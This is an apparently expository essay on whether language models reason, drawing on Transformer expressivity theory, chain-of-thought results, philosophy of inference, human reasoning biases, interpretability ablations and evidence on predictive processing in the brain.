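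### One pass through the layers

A Transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many stages can follow one another. Theorists make this precise by comparing Transformers with circuits of logic gates. They build a small circuit to do the calculation of each part of a layer, then join these into one large circuit, whose depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

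The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Its circuits have a fixed depth, gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a Transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits it keeps for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and telling whether a count is odd, which does not need a loop. But most theorists think it excludes some problems in which each step depends on the last. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists simulating finite-state machines, deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, and solving linear equations. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps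 is an example of simulating a finite-state machine.

When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved these exclusions, and it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists' confidence in the exclusions is some evidence for them, but theorists have been confident and wrong before. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a late-November blog post about the flood of AI-produced proofs in the field, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. This exponent measures how fast the number of arithmetic steps grows with the size of the matrices, and OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4.

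The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length, while real inputs are bounded. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated what a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute on bounded inputs. With 32 layers, it can in principle simulate a finite-state machine on up to 107 symbols and determine whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures are about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points.

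They grow so fast because much work that looks sequential can be done in pairs. To follow the cups through eight swaps, you can work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps at the same time, which leaves four combined moves. Pairing those leaves two, and pairing again leaves one. Eight swaps therefore take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer can simulate finite-state machines and test connections in networks of any size if it repeats a block of layers, with the number of repeats growing as the logarithm of the input length. When they trained networks on hard examples of the finite-state task, the depth the networks needed closely followed the theory.

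Brains have a related limit over short periods. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few thousandths of a second to respond, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. Loops in the cortex allow more steps when there is more time.

### Writing tokens to get more steps

Language models can also compute for longer by writing more tokens. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a chain of thought works as a loop that runs through the text. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues explain that a model's depth limits the number of serial computations it can do in one pass, but writing T intermediate tokens raises that number to T.

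How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. The main results for an input of length n are as follows.

| Intermediate tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About n | Includes every finite-state machine |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

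In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a logarithmic number of tokens might take a model slightly beyond TC⁰. Later work settled the question for models that keep a logarithmic number of digits.

The proof of the last two rows shows how text can serve as a Turing machine's tape. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To take the next step, the model needs the symbol on the machine's current square. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the current position, uses attention to find the most recent step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol written then.

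What a model can compute depends on both the number of tokens and whether each can build on the one before. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a single long chain of thought can do as much as exponentially many short ones. Blank filler tokens help in a more limited way. Charles London and Varun Kanade proved in 2025 that adding "pause" tokens strictly increases what a fixed-depth Transformer can express, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) continues this line of work. But when the filler is all present at the start, the model processes it in parallel, so it adds working space but no more sequential steps.

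These proofs depend on idealisations. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention divides all its weight equally among the top-scoring positions, each position attends only to earlier ones, and the step that rescales the vectors is slightly changed. Hongjian Jiang and colleagues showed in 2026 that ordinary softmax attention is enough to simulate any Turing machine, which removes the first idealisation for the unlimited case. But real models have a limited context, which limits the length of the tape they can simulate.

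All the positive results show only that some setting of the weights would work. They don't show that training finds it, or that a model's written steps reflect how it reaches its answer. Still, they refute the argument from architecture that a language model cannot reason because information only flows forward through its layers. That describes the computation of one token, and a model that writes a thousand tokens goes through its layers a thousand times.

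### Making sense of nonsense

An experiment with invented words gives some idea of how trained models use this machinery. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, describe it in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026). They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". They named the method after Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", though Carroll's poem is easier to follow because it keeps more real words and builds others out of familiar ones.

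They then asked language models to translate the results into English. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", part of a longer nonsense passage made from an unpublished text, was translated as "He dragged a spare chair". The original had "second" instead of "spare". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered an explanation of how federal law overrides state law in the United States from another passage. The original came from a published paper and may have been in the training data, although the model turned its example about hearing-aid labels into one about cigarettes.

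To rule out memorization, the researchers also used posts only hours or days old. One was a Reddit question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about a Dutch smoked beef and roughly recovered the original's spouse, sandwiches, supermarket shelf and puzzling label. Restoring that word changed how the model read dozens of others. A fixed filter cannot do that, and neither can a lookup table, since nobody had written these sentences before.

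The researchers conclude that the result is hard to reconcile with parroting. They are right if parroting means repeating what one has heard, but it is less clear that the result shows reasoning. Another fresh text was a sports column about the Pittsburgh Steelers' trade for a player called Smith. Gemini correctly identified the subject as American football, helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in. It translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards. The columnist argued that the team was buying at the wrong time, because Smith was at his peak after seven mediocre years. Gemini recovered the topic and the grammar and produced a typical football column, but it turned the mediocre years into years of "steady growth" and so lost the columnist's argument.

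The evidence is also thin so far. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present a few illustrations and say a full account of their results will follow. They also plot scores for 150 other passages, but the scores come from a model that rates how similar two texts are, which they call a rough measure.

They also claim that this kind of pattern matching is "a very human way of processing information", and compare it to reading a blurred word that is illegible alone but clear in a sentence. The comparison is reasonable, since in both cases many weak clues narrow down one another's meaning. Yet people seem to be much worse than the models at the nonsense task, and the researchers don't know why. They suggest that models may have learned more abstract patterns from far more text. If so, "pattern matching" refers to quite different abilities in people and in models.

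### What "just a filter" rules out

If "filter" is meant in the strict sense of a linear filter, it is false that a brain or a language model is "just a filter", because complex cells, rectified units and attention are not linear. Engineers also speak of nonlinear filters. A median filter, for instance, replaces each number with the middle value of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks from a photograph. But a cortex full of loops, or a model that takes its own output as input, goes well beyond what engineers mean by the word.

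Brains and language models are both filters in the loose sense, but calling them "just" filters doesn't rule out anything they might do. Simple pattern-detecting units, given a loop and enough memory, can carry out any computation, including checking a proof or planning a journey. If reasoning is a computation, a system made of such units could do it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas credit the statistician Cosma Shalizi with distinguishing between saying that a model is "just" some simple thing and being surprised at how much that simple thing can do. Both reactions are compatible with the same facts about the machine.

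So both the critic and the defender must choose between a false statement and an empty one. A claim about how a system computes can be more definite. For example, "it does a fixed number of steps and then answers" is true of a model that replies with a single token, but false of a model that writes a long chain of thought or a person who thinks for a minute.

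## What reasoning is, and how far human reasoning depends on familiar content

Simple units with loops and memory can carry out any computation, but that helps us decide whether machines reason only if we know what reasoning is. Philosophers define it in ways that set very different standards for a machine. People regularly fail to meet the strictest standard, so experiments on human reasoning matter to the dispute as much as the definitions do.

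### Drawing a conclusion

On the most familiar account, reasoning is moving from premises to a conclusion that they support. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, gives an example in *What is inference?* (2012). He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

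The last thought isn't inferred from the other two just because it comes after them, since unrelated thoughts often follow one another. Boghossian argues that it isn't enough for the first two to cause it, either. Thinking "I am having so much fun" might regularly cause a depressed person to think of how much suffering there is in the world, but that person hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian's explanation is that the person doesn't take the first thought to support the second. His Taking Condition requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason.

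The condition explains some puzzling facts. A mathematician would be upset to learn that an argument made its conclusion only probable, while a scientist might not mind, because the two took their premises to give different kinds of support. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, yet an ordinary person seems unable to infer it directly from them, because only a rare genius could see the axioms as supporting it without the long proof in between.

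By this standard, right answers and sensible-looking steps don't show that a machine reasons. If a model writes "the streets are wet" only because the earlier words make those words likely, it is in the same position as the depressed person. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they have no attitudes about how propositions relate to one another, and so cannot ask themselves whether two claims are consistent. Reasoning models complicate this argument because a chain of thought may include such a question, and the dispute is then about whether writing the question amounts to asking it. Boghossian also considers only conscious, voluntary reasoning, which excludes any machine that isn't conscious before the question of taking arises.

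It is hard to say what taking could be. If it is a belief that the premises justify the conclusion, young children may be incapable of it, because they may have no idea of a premise or of one belief justifying another. Yet a young child playing hide-and-seek seems to reason when she sees a friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks he wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides he must be behind the hedge.

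Lewis Carroll had found a deeper problem in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts from three statements:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write C in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs it to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise expects several million more steps.

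A belief that the premises support the conclusion is very similar to C. If it counts as another premise, the reasoner needs another belief about the longer list, and so on endlessly. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) consider treating the belief as part of applying a rule. But the reasoner would then need a further inference to work out that the rule covers the present case. They find it more plausible that a reasoner *treats* the premises as supporting the conclusion, which means handling them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it. The reasoner can do this without representing the support.

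Others would also drop the condition. The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) recommended this in a reply to Boghossian, and Declan Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily get by inference. In later work, Boghossian grants that quick inferences like the one about the rain seem to involve no state of taking, although an adult could form one.

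Carroll's regress shows that every reasoner must at some point go from premises to conclusion without first consulting another belief that the step is sound, so a critic can't demand that a machine always consult one. Neurons carry out the step in a person, and weights and vectors carry it out in a model. Both therefore "just pass from one state to the next", and this doesn't disqualify either from reasoning.

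Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, instead distinguish inference from association by the kind of step involved. An inference follows a logical rule, so it depends on the structure of the thoughts, not their subject. It also responds to evidence. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you were tricked into thinking they were yellow, you stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Argument doesn't weaken an association, which fades only when one of the two things repeatedly appears without the other.

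On this account, inference can be fast and unconscious, so machines could meet its conditions more easily than Boghossian's. But it requires thoughts with parts that a rule can act on, and rules that belong to the system's architecture. To apply it, researchers would have to look inside a model and decide whether a rule learned in training counts as part of the architecture. Responsiveness to evidence is easier to observe. In the crayon experiment on Gemma 2B, a rule stated in the prompt could compete with the model's usual answer without retraining.

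### Answering for what one says

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, treats reasoning as part of conversation. On his account, when you assert something, you take on a commitment that other people can hold you to. They keep score by working out what else your claim commits you to. If your commitments conflict, you can lose your entitlement to some of them and have to defend or withdraw them. Understanding a claim means knowing how it can be used in such exchanges. For example, "It's red" is a reason to call a raspberry ripe but a reason to call a blackberry unripe.

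In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in November 2025. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model answered that they could bring lonely people "genuine comfort" and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies showed these companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that severe and widespread harm would make a ban more defensible, but it did not say that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise a view without clearly revising its own.

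This is a single exchange, and Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow. The studies were also invented, so a conditional reply was arguably right. Muhammad raises the objection that people forget what they have said and smooth over their reversals, so few ordinary conversations would pass the test either.

On Brandom's account, likeness to the brain is largely irrelevant to whether a system reasons. Reasoning depends on whether a speaker stands by its claims or withdraws them when someone gives it good reason to, and a system could closely resemble a brain and still do neither.

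### The same answer whatever the subject

A standard based on logic is easier to measure. Modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", works equally well for statements about prime numbers and statements about rain. Someone who applies the rule itself should therefore do equally well with both.

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) turns this idea into two measures. The first, ε, is how far a model's next-token probabilities may move when someone changes the text without changing its logic, for instance by replacing a name. Suppose a model gives "wet" a probability of 0.98 and "dry" 0.02 in a problem about Ana, but 0.90 and 0.10 when Ana becomes Maria. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the differences, (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08. A model that ignored the name would score 0.

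The second measure, δ, concerns the conclusion. If a statement follows from the text by some rule, the model should give it a probability of at least 1 − δ. This works only for problems with one right continuation. "Ana is tall and Ben is short" implies that Ana is tall and that Ben is short, but no model can give both continuations a probability above one half.

Højer argues that training doesn't enforce either kind of consistency. It rewards a model for matching its data, so any consistency is a statistical regularity the model has picked up. Højer concludes that models don't reason by standard definitions, and proposes calling what they do "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction. That might not clear things up, since philosophers use "inference" for the reasoning in dispute.

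Højer is right that predicting text does not guarantee logical consistency. But this is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a child's upbringing does not guarantee it either. The argument also applies better to pre-training than to reinforcement learning.

### Simulated reasoning

A looser definition leads to the opposite conclusion. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, which they say can be purely behavioural. They think the parrot fairly described early language models but not reasoning models, which learned by imitating people's step-by-step solutions and can find a mistake in a line of thought and start again. They argue that this is a form of reasoning even if the model understands nothing. People, too, learn much of their reasoning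 by copying others, and use shortcuts without ever having understood the principles behind them.

They don't claim that models reason as people do. They call machine reasoning brittle because it lacks common sense and contact with the world, and they note that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) conclude from much the same facts that models only appear to reason. They concentrate on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it has rained. If you ask a model why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then settle on the battery, as a mechanic might. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model has learned how people write explanations and is producing a likely one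 without checking it.

Models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests, but sceptics of machine reasoning reply that the models may have been trained on many similar problems, like a student who has seen enough worked examples to recognise the format. They also argue that the hidden intermediate steps of reasoning models are still token completion.

The reply about reasoning models comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it concludes from the way a model produces its steps that the steps are not reasoning. The comparison with the student is better, since it predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar problems. But it now fails as a general explanation, because no worked example gave the exponent of matrix multiplication before OpenAI proved its value. The complaint about checking is strongest where only observation can settle the matter, as with the car. It is weaker for proofs,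 because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it.

Kempt and Lavie's definition has a different weakness. It leaves open whether a pocket calculator solves problems through an "intellectual capacity" of its own, which a definition of reasoning ought to settle.

Both sides accept that models write steps like ours, often get the right answer, and sometimes fail when the wording of a problem changes. Some critics take those failures as proof that models only match patterns, but that argument holds only if people don't fail in the same way.

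### Four cards and a bar

The best-known evidence about people comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the puzzle and tests both people and models on new versions of it. In the puzzle, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

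- D: turn it over, because any number except 3 would break the rule.
- F: leave it, because the rule doesn't mention F.
- 3: leave it. If there is a D on the back, the card obeys the rule, and if there is another letter, the rule doesn't apply.
- 7: turn it over, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most of Wason's participants chose D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They seemed to be checking whether every 3 has a D, which the rule doesn't require. Mathematical training helps, but in one study, mathematics students and academic mathematicians still solved an abstract version like this one less than half the time.

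Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. Far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to D and 7. Psychologists call this a content effect, a change in how well someone reasons that comes from subject matter irrelevant to the logic. However, people are judging whether a rule is true in the first version and who might be breaking it in the second, which could account for some of the improvement.

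Syllogisms, short arguments with two premises, show a similar effect. Many people accept that if all students read and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if all students read and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when they found the conclusion believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

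Lampinen and colleagues found both effects in language models, using new problems that the models could not have seen in training. People and every model tested judged syllogisms more accurately when the logic agreed with ordinary beliefs. On the card task, people as a group did no better than chance, though those who took longer did better, mainly on the realistic rules. The models generally did better than people, but their scores differed more between realistic and arbitrary rules. On an easier task, working out what follows from statements such as "puddles are bigger than seas", both people and models did well whatever the content.

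These were models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. But given these results, critics can't treat content effects as a sign that a system isn't reasoning at all unless they are willing to say the same of most people.

Some human reasoning seems to ignore content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues in which participants read a statement of the form "if P then Q". P then appeared for a twentieth of a second between masking images, too briefly for them to notice it consciously, and afterwards they processed Q more easily. Showing Q in the same way did not make P easier to process, although a simple association between the two should work in both directions.

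In another experiment, Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. With modus ponens, people judged logic faster and more accurately than believability. When logic and belief conflicted, as in a valid argument that feathers are heavy, the conflict interfered with judgments about belief but hardly affected judgments about logic, which is nearly the reverse of belief bias. So people may follow this simple rule almost automatically, whatever the subject, and depend more on content when a problem needs a harder step, as the 7 card does.

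### Chicago and the painting

Logic puzzles are a small part of anyone's reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday causes and effects. Lupyan also worked on the nonsense-word experiment. Each of the 433 problems was a very short story with a gap, and participants chose between two ways of filling it. In one story, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the choice is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali.

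It is still north, since turning around doesn't move anyone. The same is true if the story is about a painting. A person who consulted a world model, an internal representation that keeps the structure of the situation, should find the two stories equally easy, but someone who matched patterns might not. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago brings to mind the outdoors, where compass directions are fixed, while a painting suggests a room, where people seldom think about north.

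People got 71% of all the problems right, where guessing would give 50%. On compass problems they scored 64% with distant landmarks such as cities and 58% with nearby objects such as paintings. This difference is in the predicted direction but small.

Another pair of results fits the explanation less well. If a painting makes people think of directions from where they stand, it should help them with problems about "in front of" and "behind". But people also did worse on those problems when the objects were nearby, scoring 67% compared with 75% for distant objects. Studdiford and Lupyan mistakenly report the opposite in their discussion section.

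Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. For models with public weights, the researchers measured how strongly each one preferred the right answer to the wrong one. Each of the 11 categories of problem had two forms, one where the answer was an outcome and one where it was a cause. Across these 22 combinations, the preferences of gemma-4-12b, a Google model, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was weaker for individual problems, but it remained after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were and how predictable they were to GPT-2.

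People might have made these errors through inattention, so the researchers tested a second group and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. This group had 70 people according to the main text, but 49 according to the methods section. Participants' accuracy on the two rounds correlated at 0.60. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, though the comparison is unclear because Studdiford and Lupyan describe repeating only the questions that people had missed. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers, which suggests that many weren't simply guessing.

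### Switching off parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the likeness. The attention step in a Transformer layer consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers sorted the heads by what affected them.

They took a story, such as the one about the painting, and either replaced "north" with "south", which changes the right answer, or replaced "painting" with "mountain", which doesn't. They ran the model on the changed story, copied the output of one head into a run on the original story, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They counted the head as content-sensitive if the change from "painting" to "mountain" shifted the preference more, and as abstraction-sensitive if the change from "north" to "south" did. They averaged the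 results over many stories.

Next they switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, a few at a time. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made gemma-4-12b's answers less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the likeness less than switching off heads at random. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers combined the results for 15 models. They conclude that models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

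The conclusion about models has reasonable support, but removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than removing random heads did. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so some of the lost likeness could come from general damage to how the models process a story.

A follow-up used sets of stories that differed only in an irrelevant object. Content-sensitive heads again better explained which versions people found hard, but a head that ignores the object responds the same way to every version, so it could not have explained the difference. The model's preferences also correlated modestly (0.40) with people's accuracy on these stories, which is more informative.

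### From models back to people

The same follow-up raises doubts about some of the answers the researchers counted as correct. In one story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the coffee isn't on the stove. 79% of people chose that answer, but fewer than 1% chose it when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew.

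Readers expect the sentences of a story to be related. Someone who turns on a stove when there is a stew on the table probably means to heat the stew, while fewer people heat coffee that way. When almost everyone gives the "wrong" answer, it is more likely that they understood the story differently from the experimenters than that they all made the same mistake in reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the likelier option. A clearer example is their finding that people were twice as likely to say that a table got wet when a teapot fell over as when a jar did, although both were empty.

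Even if every item were clear, the experiment wouldn't show that people's brains work by pattern matching, because the researchers examined mechanisms only in models. Inferring that people use the same mechanism has the weakness Guest and Martin illustrate with two clocks that keep the same time by different means. A model trained on human writing could learn which assumptions people usually make without arriving at them as people do. Studdiford and Lupyan mention a rival explanation, that people use abstract models of a situation but have limited time and memory for working with them. Those limits would also produce regular, predictable errors. The experiment does show that pattern matching is enough to produce something like the human results, which makes it a serious candidate for explaining them.

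The most accurate models complicate the claim that likeness to people is evidence of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human 71%, and both matched people's answers less closely because they avoided common mistakes. Gemma-4-12b, which resembled people most, got only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 did resemble people in one way, as it wrote longer chains of thought on the problems that people found harder. The researchers couldn't examine the internals of the most accurate models, but they suspect that these models still match patterns and are better at choosing a suitable abstraction for each task.

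Human errors can reflect a limit of competence, the ability a system has, or only of performance, what it shows on a given occasion. A good arithmetician, for example, makes mistakes when tired. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that their participants' errors are too consistent and predictable to dismiss as momentary lapses. But consistent errors don't prove that an ability is missing. Nearly everyone sees two equal lines as unequal when the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward, but can use a ruler to find out that they are equal.

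Studdiford and Lupyan accept this point. They don't deny that people can form abstract causal models, and they note that someone who puts the painting on the wrong side of Ali can step back and see the mistake. They didn't test how often this happens, since the retest asked people to justify their answers without helping to correct them. Slower participants did better on the card task, which offers some indirect support.

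The same distinction applies to machines, so a model's failure with the painting doesn't settle what it can do. To show a real difference between people and models, a critic would need evidence that people can recover from such errors in circumstances where models cannot. Shared errors don't show that models reason either, because a system with no ability to reason could make them too.

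## Whether brains learn by prediction, as language models do

Defenders who want a deeper likeness than shared mistakes often point to learning. Alexander, for example, holds that the brain learns largely by predicting sensation, much as a language model learns by predicting text. If so, this likeness matters more than most, because both systems get much of whatever ability to reason they have from learning. But most of the evidence is about whether brains predict, not whether they learn by predicting. A brain could constantly anticipate words and still owe most of its abilities to another kind of learning.

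### A guess, an error and a correction

The theory behind the claim is predictive processing, also known as predictive coding. It treats the brain as a stack of levels, with the senses at the bottom. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies it to language, with sounds at the lowest level, meaning at the highest, and syllables, words and phrases in between. In the usual version, one cycle has four steps:

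1. A higher level sends down a guess about the activity in the level below.
2. The lower level compares the guess with the signal coming from the senses.
3. It sends up the difference, the prediction error.
4. The higher level changes its guess to reduce the error.

Suppose the guess is a brightness of 10 and the signal is 14, so the error is 4. If each correction removes half the error, the next guesses are 12, 13 and 13.5. Perception consists of these corrections. Learning is a slower change in the connections that produce the guess. If the signal in this situation is usually 14, the connections change until the first guess is close to 14.

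A language model's training also turns errors into changes, and the error has an exact measure, called surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

The experiment in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) used a podcast in which a man throws down some cookies "to try to entice the" animals he wants to photograph. GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 as the next word, which is a surprisal of −log₂ 0.82, or about 0.29 bits. A word with a probability of 0.01 would have a surprisal of about 6.6 bits.

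The next-token loss, the penalty in pre-training, is the same quantity averaged over the training text, usually with natural logarithms.

In predictive processing, errors arise at every level during ordinary perception, whereas a language model's error is computed only at its output and only during training. When someone chats with a finished model, nothing compares its probabilities with the user's next word.

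Predicting and correcting are also not enough for reasoning, as the retina again shows. In 1982 Mandyam Srinivasan, Simon Laughlin and Andreas Dubs described its comparison of a spot with the surrounding ring as a prediction. In their description, the spot's brightness is predicted from the ring's, and the cell passes on the error.

### Evidence that people anticipate words

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative swing in voltage, called the N400, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The first study of it ended the sentence "He takes his coffee with cream and" with either "sugar" or "dog" (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024, *Strong Prediction*). Every word produces an N400, but unexpected words produce larger ones. The more people choose a word when asked to complete the sentence, the smaller its N400 tends to be, with correlations of −0.9 or stronger in some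 studies.

A word might also be easier to process because its meaning is close to that of earlier words, without any prediction. To test this, Michaelov and colleagues had people read sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed", followed by "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". They compared several explanations of the N400, including similarity of meaning and surprisal calculated with GPT-3, and found that surprisal accounted for it best.

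The match isn't exact. In *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, the best single predictor of N400 amplitude was surprisal to the power 0.6, so ten times the surprisal goes with only about four times the response. The interpretation is also unsettled, because a word that is hard to predict is usually also hard to fit into the sentence. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, from July 2026, describes the mechanism as still widely debated.

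Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022), in *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, looked for prediction in people listening to audiobooks, using an hour of scalp recordings from 19 people and nine hours of magnetic recordings from three others. They compared three accounts of the brain's responses. In the first, listeners do not predict; in the second, they predict only when the context strongly suggests a word; and in the third, they predict all the time, so the response to every word depends on its surprisal. The third fitted best, even after the researchers allowed for how common each word was, how it sounded and how hard it was to fit into the context. Unexpected meanings, parts of speech and speech sounds also had separate effects, as one would expect if the brain predicts at many levels.

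A smaller brain-scan study, *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026), had a similar result. In eight listeners, surprisal still predicted activity in language areas after the researchers removed the effect of how fast the words came.

This is good evidence that people are sensitive to how predictable words are. It is weaker evidence that people resemble language models, because Heilbron and colleagues used GPT-2 only to measure how expected each word was, and it could do that without processing language as people do.

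### Activity before the word arrives

The N400 comes after the word, so it is only indirect evidence of prediction. Goldstein and colleagues looked for brain activity that came before the word. First they had 50 people read a transcript of the podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words in turn. On average 28% guessed a given word correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. How predictable a word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2.

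Goldstein and colleagues then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains, without asking them to guess anything. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and used a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the signal at an electrode. They fitted a separate sum for each of several moments before and after the word began. The sums predicted the signal better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the patients heard the word. Where GPT-2's guess was wrong, the signal before the word began matched that guess, and the signal afterwards matched the word that was spoken.

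They concluded that brains and models share three principles: both predict the next word before it arrives, measure afterwards how unexpected it was, and represent words in context. In September 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* still presented these principles as established, although the evidence for the first was by then in serious doubt.

The trouble is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. Suppose a listener has just heard "Sherlock" and the brain is responding to that word alone. A researcher who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can infer that the current word is probably "Sherlock", and so predict the brain's response to it. The researcher could therefore use an equation to predict the brain's response from the later word even though the brain had not predicted that word.

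*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with things that cannot predict anything, including the sound of the speech. The coming word's list of numbers predicted the sound heard before the word began, and did so better for predictable words, as with brain recordings. The effect also appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. It remained after both corrections that researchers had relied on, deleting repeated word pairs and subtracting what the previous word revealed about the next. The matches with GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same source, since GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words and the guess therefore carries information about them.

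Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, using the same podcast recordings and about ten hours of magnetic recordings. If the brain activates a word in advance, its activity before the word should resemble its activity on hearing it. They fitted their equation to signals from about 0.3 seconds after a word began, then applied it to earlier signals. Before the word, it worked only on signals from immediately beforehand, and even that overlap disappeared when they removed the correlation between earlier and later brain activity.

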